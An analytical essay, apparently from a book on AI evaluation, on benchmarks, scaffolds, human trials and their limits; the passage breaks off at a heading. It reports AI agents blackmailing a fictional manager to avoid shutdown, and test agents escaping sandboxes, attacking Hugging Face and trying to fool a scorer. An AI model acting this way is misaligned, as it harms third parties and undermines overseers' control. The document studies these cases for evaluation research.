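To find out what benchmarks cover, the researchers audited ten influential ones and a test of automated judges, then added five more benchmarks. The sample ranges from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, to τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's rules.

Two trained coders, neither of them an author, read each benchmark's documentation and scored how well the benchmark covers eight dimensions: handling unclear requests, letting the user steer the process, helping the user verify the answer, remembering earlier turns, maintaining shared understanding, sharing the work of fixing misunderstandings, adapting to the individual user, and realistic workflow and oversight. They gave a 0 if the benchmark did not cover the dimension, a 1 if it covered it partly or incidentally, and a 2 if it measured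 it explicitly.

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores, or 94 per cent. Most of the scores were 0, so they would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.87, which is high. In the main audit it was lowest, at 0.58, for handling unclear requests, because the coders found it hard to tell whether a benchmark measured clarification or only included it incidentally.

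All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on verification support, which covers anything that helps a user check an answer, such as a statement of uncertainty or a citation. Fifteen also scored 0 on steering the process, and τ-bench scored 1.

The researchers call verification support "absent", which is slightly too strong. One coder gave a 1 to HELM, a broad set of tests, because it includes measures of explanations. The final score was 0, on the grounds that those measures serve researchers rather than users. A more generous reader might give a few more 1s, since the scoring rules allowed a 1 for explanations that nobody had tested on users. But neither coder gave any benchmark a 2, so a model could rank first on every benchmark in the sample without anyone having measured whether its users can catch its mistakes.

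Benchmarks built from real users' prompts can still have this problem, because what the designers chose to grade mattered more than where the prompts came from. WildBench draws its 1,024 tasks from more than a million real conversations, but it grades one response per task against a checklist and scored 0 on six of the eight dimensions. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote for the better one, earned points on four dimensions. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, earned a point on only one.

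Four benchmarks in the sample do focus on interaction, but Vishwarupe and colleagues consider them fragmented. Only one fully measures adaptation to the individual user, and a different one fully measures realistic workflow. They overlap more on memory of earlier turns, which three of the four fully measure.

The researchers picked benchmarks for their relevance, not at random, and took their dimensions from research on how people use computers. They concede that dimensions from another field, such as research on how models exploit flawed rewards, would have produced a different audit. They also needed to run some models, because an audit of documentation can't show that the missing measurements would have changed anyone's opinion of a model.

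### The same scaffold on three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues put 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which left out important details, to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered every question under four scaffolds, each consisting only of a different set of standing instructions. This produced 180 transcripts, 60 per model. Two coders scored them from 0 to 2 on three of the dimensions without knowing which scaffold each transcript came from.

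The researchers illustrate the scaffolds with a person who takes lisinopril for blood pressure and asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. Under the plain scaffold, the model answers directly. Under "clarification first", it asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests. Under "plan and confirm", it proposes steps and waits for approval. Under "evaluation support", it answers, states its confidence and assumptions, and explains how to check the advice.

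The table gives the average score for verification support on the 12 incomplete questions.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarification first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Plan and confirm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Evaluation support | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The evaluation-support scaffold raised Claude's average from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum on all 12 questions, but left GPT-4o's average at 0.33. If the scaffold had added the same 1.58 points to both models, GPT-4o would have reached 1.91. Because a scaffold's effect can depend on the model, a company that wants to know how a scaffold will work with its model has to test the two together, rather than test each separately and add up the results.

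The experiment supports this conclusion better than it supports the paper's further claim that the gap in the audit "cannot be closed at the model level". The three models responded very differently to identical instructions, so the choice of model also matters. Llama scored highest with no special scaffold, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. A developer might be able to train a model to offer verification support unprompted.

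Each average rests on only 12 transcripts, and GPT-4o was already two years old. GPT-4o may sometimes respond to the scaffold even though its average did not change. GPT-4o's potassium illustration, which was not part of the blinded test, received full marks for verification support.

A high score may not mean useful help either. Across all four scaffolds, Claude offered about as much verification support on the three complete questions (0.75) as on the incomplete ones (0.79). The scale doesn't distinguish a warning that a reader needs from a routine one that she will learn to skip. No patient or lawyer took part, so the coders could judge only whether the text gave readers a way to check it. Researchers need trials with human participants to learn whether anyone would use it. Because the test included the scaffold, it evaluated the system rather than the model alone, but it remained in the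 data frame.

### Naming the model, scaffold and context

Vishwarupe and colleagues want every claim about alignment to name the model, scaffold and context tested. "Model M is aligned" would become "model M under scaffold S in context C scores X on dimensions D". For their own experiment, they would report something like "Claude Opus 4.7, with instructions to support verification, scored 2 out of 2 for doing so on 12 incomplete medical, legal and technical questions, with no real users".

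They offer a reporting template with six entries:

- the level of the claim
- the evidence about the model, including how developers trained it
- the evidence about interaction, by dimension
- the scaffold, and whether the researchers varied it
- the context, including users, tasks and supervision
- the combinations of model, scaffold and context that the evidence supports

"Not measured" is an acceptable entry. If a paper claims safe deployment but enters "not measured" under interaction, a reviewer can immediately see the contradiction. A hospital may find the context entry most useful, because it would show that nobody had tested the product with doctors.

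The proposal only requires researchers to say where the frame ends, not to widen it. In this it resembles Selbst and colleagues' advice to state the contextual limits of a result.

The claim by Vishwarupe and colleagues that evidence from one level gives an upper bound for claims at higher levels is wrong as stated. It implies that a product should do no better than its model did on a benchmark, but Claude scored 0.42 with the plain scaffold, which they treat as the response-level baseline, and 2.00 with a better scaffold. People can also improve a result, as the recruiters at Jobindex did for fairness. A benchmark score, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how good a product is.

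Developers may object that they need scores they can compare across companies, and that every deployment is different. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly, since three models and four scaffolds make 12, and adding five groups of users would make 60. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that laboratories agree on a few standard scaffolds and test every model under each of them. Scores would then remain comparable, although a company with an unusual scaffold would still have to run its own tests.

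Companies might also reply that they already monitor their products in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but note that operational figures such as clicks, response times and returning customers show whether the product serves the company. Return visits don't show that the product's answers are correct, because a user who trusts a wrong answer may well come back the next day.

### How evaluations are spread

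The concentration on models is older than these benchmarks. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided safety evaluations into three layers according to what they examine:

- *Capability*: the AI system and its technical parts, including its training data, outputs and filters.
- *Human interaction*: the people who use the system, including whether it works equally well for different groups and whether they rely on it too much.
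- *Systemic impact*: society, the economy and the natural environment once the system is in wide use.

Misinformation is their main example. At the capability layer, researchers can count how often a system makes false statements. At the human interaction layer, they can study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and whether the application labels its output clearly. At the systemic layer, they can study whether the public loses trust in the news, which depends partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts.

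The capability layer covers both the algorithmic and the data frame, and it also includes filters outside the model. The other two layers divide the sociotechnical frame. Weidinger and colleagues stress that the boundaries are gradual and that researchers can work on all three layers at once. For example, a tester who tries to make a system misbehave is usually measuring its capability, but the effort she needs also indicates how hard it would be for someone else to misuse it.

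A Google DeepMind team (2023) collected every evaluation of generative AI known to its authors and reviewers on 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6 per cent examined capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. These figures don't measure the effort or knowledge that went into each evaluation, and one good study of the labour market could be worth more than ten benchmarks. The figures are also three years old, but *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) made the same complaint two years later, that testing examines only the technology and misses what happens in schools, banks and clinics.

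In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed a different literature and found a similar imbalance. They extracted 791 measures from 257 peer-reviewed papers that proposed ways to assess whether an AI system follows ethical principles such as fairness, privacy or transparency. They recorded which part of the system each measure examines.

| Part of the system | Measures | Share |
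|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 128 | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some measures cover several parts. Few cover the full system, and most of those estimate energy use or emissions.

Interaction makes up a larger share here than in the DeepMind count, partly because Rismani and colleagues included research on trust, which almost always involves asking or watching users. Without the 84 trust measures, the share falls to 120 out of 707, or 17 per cent. The rest of the difference may come from the samples, since this review covered many kinds of AI and the DeepMind count covered only generative systems.

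Rismani and colleagues also asked how each measure relates to harm, using terms from safety engineering. A part of the system has a measurable *attribute*. When the attribute leaves its safe range, there is a *hazard*, which may lead to a *harm* that a person experiences. For instance, the HONEST score is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. A high score indicates a hazard, but it does not describe the reader who experiences the harm.

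The reviewers found no case in the 257 papers where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27 per cent of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the number. An engineer who reduces a model's HONEST score from 10 to 5 per cent has probably improved the model, but she can't learn from these papers how many people she has spared from harm, or whether 5 per cent is low enough. The review covered only computing research, so papers in other fields, such as medicine or social science, might contain such evidence.

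### A company that exists only as text

Some researchers now test models in simulated workplaces, which resemble deployment much more than a list of questions does. The best-known example is Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", meaning that a model acts on its own and does harm to reach a goal or protect itself. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, as Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post on the study.

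The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that each model worked as an email agent with access to a company's sensitive data and could send messages without human oversight. In one scenario, the agent learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody had instructed the agent to do anything malicious. In a text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta reached 80 per cent.

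The company, the manager and the affair in the blackmail scenario were fictional and existed only in the model's input text. The study falls outside the sociotechnical frame because no real manager could refuse to give in, and no real technician could notice the email and cut off the agent's access. Even the assistance game includes a person who responds to the robot.

The study belongs in the data frame. Its authors took a social goal, that an agent should not blackmail anyone, and turned it into a rate that they could count. They could also question the inputs by rewriting the scenario. The 96 per cent supports a claim about what one model does with a particular text, but it isn't an estimate of how often office assistants blackmail their managers. A rough estimate of that would need three factors:

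P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(blackmail | situation) × P(nobody stops it)

The study measures only the middle factor. Suppose that one deployment in 100,000 presents an agent with both a threat of shutdown and a secret to exploit, and that checks on outgoing email catch nine attempts in ten. The probability of harm is then 0.00001 × 0.96 × 0.1, or about one in a million. Ten million deployments would still produce about ten cases. The first and last factors are invented, and learning their true values would require a study of real companies.

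A model may behave differently in a real office than in a simulated one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model takes the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a fictional AI would. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the different name weakened the link to the character that safety training had taught the model.

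If they are right, the blackmail rate partly reflects the stories in the training data. This is only partly reassuring, because a real inbox that contained both an affair and a plan to replace the agent would also read like a story, and the model might continue it in the same way, by blackmailing a real person.

A narrow boundary was a sound choice for this study. Nobody could ethically arrange for a model to blackmail a real manager, and researchers can show that models from several companies are capable of this behavior without estimating how often the opportunity arises. Running every model on the same text also allows a fair comparison. But a simulation protects outsiders only if the agent can't get out of it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test.

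### What later models did

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation, never resorting to blackmail. But if a model blackmails in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The more important question is whether the models improved in general or only on this test.

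Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this with experimental versions of older models. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down a similar temptation. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1 per cent.

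Another dataset worked just as well with a small fraction of the text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the assistant never faces the dilemma itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Because the training data hardly resembled the tests, the improvement is better evidence of a general change in the model's behaviour.

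Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Training against a fixed test belongs to the algorithmic frame because it takes the scenario and the definition of misbehaviour as given. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

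Their explanation for the original failure also involves a boundary. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no software tools. That had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but it did not carry over to agents that could send email. This resembles what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. Adding tool descriptions to the old training exercises substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the model did not need the tools in those exercises.

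These results come from the company that makes the models and mostly concern invented situations. They show that developers can change how a model acts in such situations by changing only the model. The table gives the answers to the four questions for this test and the others.

| Test | Whose output? | Open to question or change | Held fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level benchmark | The model's answers | The model | The prompts and the scoring rule | The scaffold and the user |
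| Scaffold experiment | The model's answers under each scaffold | The model and the scaffold | The questions and the scoring scale | Whether anybody could check the answers |
| Agentic misalignment study | An email agent's actions | The model and the wording of the story | What the invented people do | Anyone who could respond, and how often the situation arises |
| Training against similar scenarios | The retrained model's actions | The training data | The kind of scenario | Situations unlike the scenarios |

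### Does safety belong to the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that few questions about safety can be answered by looking at a model alone. They were mainly concerned with misuse, and their central example is phishing. A phishing email may just mention a deadline and ask someone to click a link, and the same email could come from an honest colleague. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input.

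Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests to write emails that ask the recipient to open a link, 990 from honest users and 10 from criminals. If the requests look alike, any rule will refuse both groups at about the same rate. To stop nine of the ten criminals, the model would have to refuse about 891 honest users. An email scanner that can inspect the link avoids this tradeoff, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend placing most defences against misuse outside the model. The company that runs the model can also review the hundreds of requests one account has made, which give more evidence of misuse than any single request.

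They extend the argument to biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would also be ordinary questions about bioengineering. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 by ordinary standards, but one may judge it less safe because it can produce a weapon design that GPT-2 could not. The ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it more dangerous.

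Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with the essay *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argued that we can sometimes make AI safer by intervening directly on the model, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. Choosing between them takes judgement, and he thought blanket statements for or against either were unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a safe model doesn't guarantee safe use is compatible with O'Keefe's claim that changing a model can make use safer. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that aligning models is useless. They say a model should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

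They still disagree about how much developers can achieve by working on the model, which depends on the claim being made. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about claims such as "this model can't help with fraud" or "this model is safe for schools". Evidence for these claims has to come from the setting in which the model is used. For example, a request for an essay may be cheating or legitimate practice depending on what the teacher has set, and the model doesn't have that information.

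O'Keefe is right when the harm is visible in what the model does or produces, as with blackmail. The agent in Anthropic's scenario had read the emails, so it had the context to recognise that its message was a threat. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, that the model lacks the relevant facts, doesn't apply there, and they say themselves that it holds less strongly for failures other than misuse. O'Keefe is also right when a model lacks a dangerous ability altogether, since a criminal can't get a weapon design from GPT-2 by hiding his purpose. Whether the model still lacks that ability would need checking again if someone gave it new tools.

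Agents have moved part of the AI system's boundary since 2024. A model that builds a fake web page, writes an email and sends it has the whole fraud in its context and could refuse. But a criminal can split the work, asking one model for the email and another for the page, so that each request looks harmless.

Who tests a model also affects what the public learns about it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer has good reason to look for faults it can fix by retraining, but much less reason to look for misuse it can't prevent, because if it found some it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. They therefore want outside groups with suitable incentives to lead the testing for misuse, and to use it as an early warning for the people who run email systems, social networks and other likely targets.

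## Trials that measure people using a model

Researchers now run randomised trials that compare people who are allowed to use a language model with people who are not, much like the Wisconsin and Utah trials of risk scores.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including some irrelevant details. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, choosing from five options, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

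The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

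| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

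The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users had named one, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer answer had more chances to match. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. On the course of action, where models and participants each gave a single answer, the gap was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. But the scoring rule can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because the same rule applied to both groups.

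### Where the right answers were lost

Averaged over the three models, the losses were:

From the full text to the conversation: 94.9 − 68.6 = 26.3 points

From the conversation to the final answer: 68.6 − 34.5 = 34.1 points, or slightly more

The larger loss therefore came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy written case and what a patient actually says the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The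 paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

Two participants with the brain bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. That participant got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The second participant left out a critical fact, but a doctor would probably have asked about it. Other mistakes by the models had nothing to do with missing information. In one conversation, the advice was to call an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

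As for the second loss, the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Someone who copied out every suggestion would have scored about 69 per cent, but a list of possible illnesses doesn't tell a real patient whether to call an ambulance.

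People with medical training don't necessarily perform as well with a model as the model does alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who used AI read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

### Exams and simulated patients

Neither of two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions from medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the matching questions, but fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the scenario right.

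In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also too uniform, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The scenarios in which they most often named a relevant condition also differed from those in which people did. With only ten scenarios per model, Bean and colleagues can't rule out a moderate relationship between the simulated and human results, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have missed the failure.

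Simulated patients may still be useful for training. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), researchers trained a model on simulated patients and compared it with the untrained version in 120 text consultations. The trained model scored 0.73 points higher on a five-point scale. However, the patients in these consultations were psychiatrists acting out a case, who know which facts a clinician needs, so the improvement may not carry over to people who don't.

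### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models do well on biology benchmarks, which raises the concern that they could help inexperienced people acquire the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated this concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus, and the participants worked without guidance for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access only to the internet.

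The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis, so the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed without a model, about 14 would succeed with one, but any number from 7 to 26 is plausible. Because the pooling wasn't planned, this is weaker evidence. Still, on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the model group than in the group without a model. The trial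 found no significant difference, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

The participants' accounts suggest why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a manual skill. And 40 per cent of the participants who had models never uploaded an image to one.

Novices benefited much more in an on-screen trial published the same month. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The manual work in the other trial may explain the difference in results, although the participants and tasks also differed.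 Both trials used models from 2025, so neither shows how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

### How much of the sociotechnical frame a trial reaches

These trials include a user and an interface inside the boundary, which corresponds to the human interaction layer in Weidinger and colleagues' scheme. They leave out the organisations and rules around the user. The medical trial ended once a participant chose a course of action. In a real case, a nurse on the phone might correct a bad choice, or a patient who rightly decided to see a doctor might wait three weeks for an appointment. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, stages at which suppliers and the law could stop someone.

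Trials also simplify the user. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, notes that people may ask about made-up symptoms differently from their own. It is hard to say which way this affects the results, because a real patient can answer follow-up questions that a scenario doesn't cover but may also be frightened or in pain.

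A trial can include more of the institution. Playtech's *AI la facultate* describes a trial from October 2026 at the University of Maryland, with 30 teachers and 2,379 students. Randomly chosen teachers had an AI assistant added to their course website for a semester. Among students taking the same courses, final grades were 4.12 points lower out of 100 in classes with the assistant. In the full sample, the difference was 2.88 points and was not statistically significant.

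Fewer than 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant. If using it had caused the entire 2.88-point difference, each user would have had to lose about 20 points, which is hard to believe when 40 per cent of them used it only once. The difference may come from something else that changed in those classes, or from chance, since there were only 30 teachers. The trial supports a claim about offering an assistant to a class, but provides little evidence about how using it affects a student.

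| Trial | Whose output? | Open to question or change | Held fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbots | The participant's final answer | Whether people used a chatbot, and which one | The scenarios and the doctors' answers | Clinics, and what happened to the patient next |
| Biology laboratory | The novice's laboratory results | Access to models | The tasks, equipment and supplies | Obtaining materials, help from other people, the law |
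| On-screen biology | The novice's answers | Access to models | The problems and time limits | Laboratory work |
| Maryland courses | Students' grades | Whether a class had the assistant | The courses and the grading scale | Effects after the semester |

### What a human trial costs

The participants in the medical trial received only £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, but publication was slow. The researchers finished collecting data in October 2024, and the paper appeared online in February 2026, almost 16 months later. By then OpenAI had phased out the model they had tested, and a spokesperson told CNA that newer ones were significantly better at answering health questions. One of the paper's co-authors, a family doctor, replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. OpenAI's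 evidence was internal data showing that newer models make fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes could reduce the first loss, but the data don't show that users have become better at recognising a correct suggestion.

Laboratory trials take far more time. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of the 153 participants, almost 24,000 hours in all. They expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

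A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 320 people in each arm to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. On the same schedule, that is 640 people and about 100,000 hours in total.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of people using a model should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, instead of testing whether it helped. Such descriptions are valuable, as the 30 medical conversations show, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how large the effect might be. The laboratory trial's estimate is imprecise, but it makes an increase of more than 2.6 times unlikely for the models tested.

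New models can also come out during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the version, so that readers know what caused the result. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they were released, in the last weeks of the trial. This kept participants' access closer to a real user's, but the result comes from a mixture of models. Members of the control group may also use commercial AI tools after hours, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people assigned to work without models admitted to using AI occasionally.

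### Early warnings and upper bounds

Developers can test a model alone within days of finishing it and repeat the test for every new version. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, while novices using 2025 models scored 28 per cent. By May 2026 the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, but nobody could have updated the novices' score that quickly.

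Scores like these are useful as an early warning of a dangerous ability. If they rise, a developer can strengthen safeguards before running a human trial, and a false alarm does relatively little harm. They are much less useful as evidence that a product helps people. The 94.9 per cent score in the medical study did not indicate that chatbot users would do worse than people with a search engine, because a test of the model alone has no control group.

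A stronger argument treats the model's own score as an upper bound, on the assumption that people can lose some of what the model offers but can't add to it. The assumption is easy to state formally. Let m be the chance that the model gives the right answer, a the chance that the person accepts a right answer, and b the chance that she finds the answer herself when the model is wrong. Then

P(person is right) = m × a + (1 − m) × b

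The bound fails whenever the person adds more right answers, (1 − m) × b, than she loses, m × (1 − a). Suppose the model is right 20 per cent of the time. She accepts 90 per cent of its right answers, and when the model is wrong she finds the right answer herself 15 per cent of the time. She is then right 18 + 12 = 30 per cent of the time, 1.5 times as often as the model.

In the medical trial, the models scored so high alone that people could add little. The bound is least reliable when the model's score is low, which is also when a developer would most like to take it as reassurance that the model poses no danger.

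The on-screen biology trial provides some evidence of this. The best models alone often beat the novices who used them. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. A few participants had found some of the exam questions online, so the result is uncertain. But the novices also had several models, a search engine and hours to work, while each model answered on its own.

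Refusals can also make a model's score too low to serve as a bound. On one of the tests, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer. A person can rephrase a refused question or try another model, and almost 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers combine benchmarks with human studies of the most serious risks, and publish the scores of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combined score is needed because nobody could have learned the medical trial's result from the other two: people using a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than either the chatbot alone or people without one.

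## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test

Testing a model alone is usually quick and puts nobody at risk. But in July 2026, one such test ended with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

Two first-hand reports appeared on 26 August. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes the test, the break-in and its own response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and wrote. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read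 most of them, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They found errors in its work and worry that its summaries were too charitable to the agents.

### From a hacking test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in software into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to learn what safeguards it needs. It switches off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would hide the model's full ability. Each agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment that is meant to have no open route to the internet or to other agents. In July, however, the sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages.

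Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on the shared service asking others for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some had found ways to reach the internet.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details publicly exposed and passed them on. The next day agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 eventually took part. They gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not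 connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR reads the transcripts as showing that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so most of their joint work went into finding a way to fool that check.

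As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

METR's evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. A model classified the agents and the researchers did not check its work closely, so the exact split is uncertain. If METR is right about the main motive, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed it.

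### The attack as the conduct of a model

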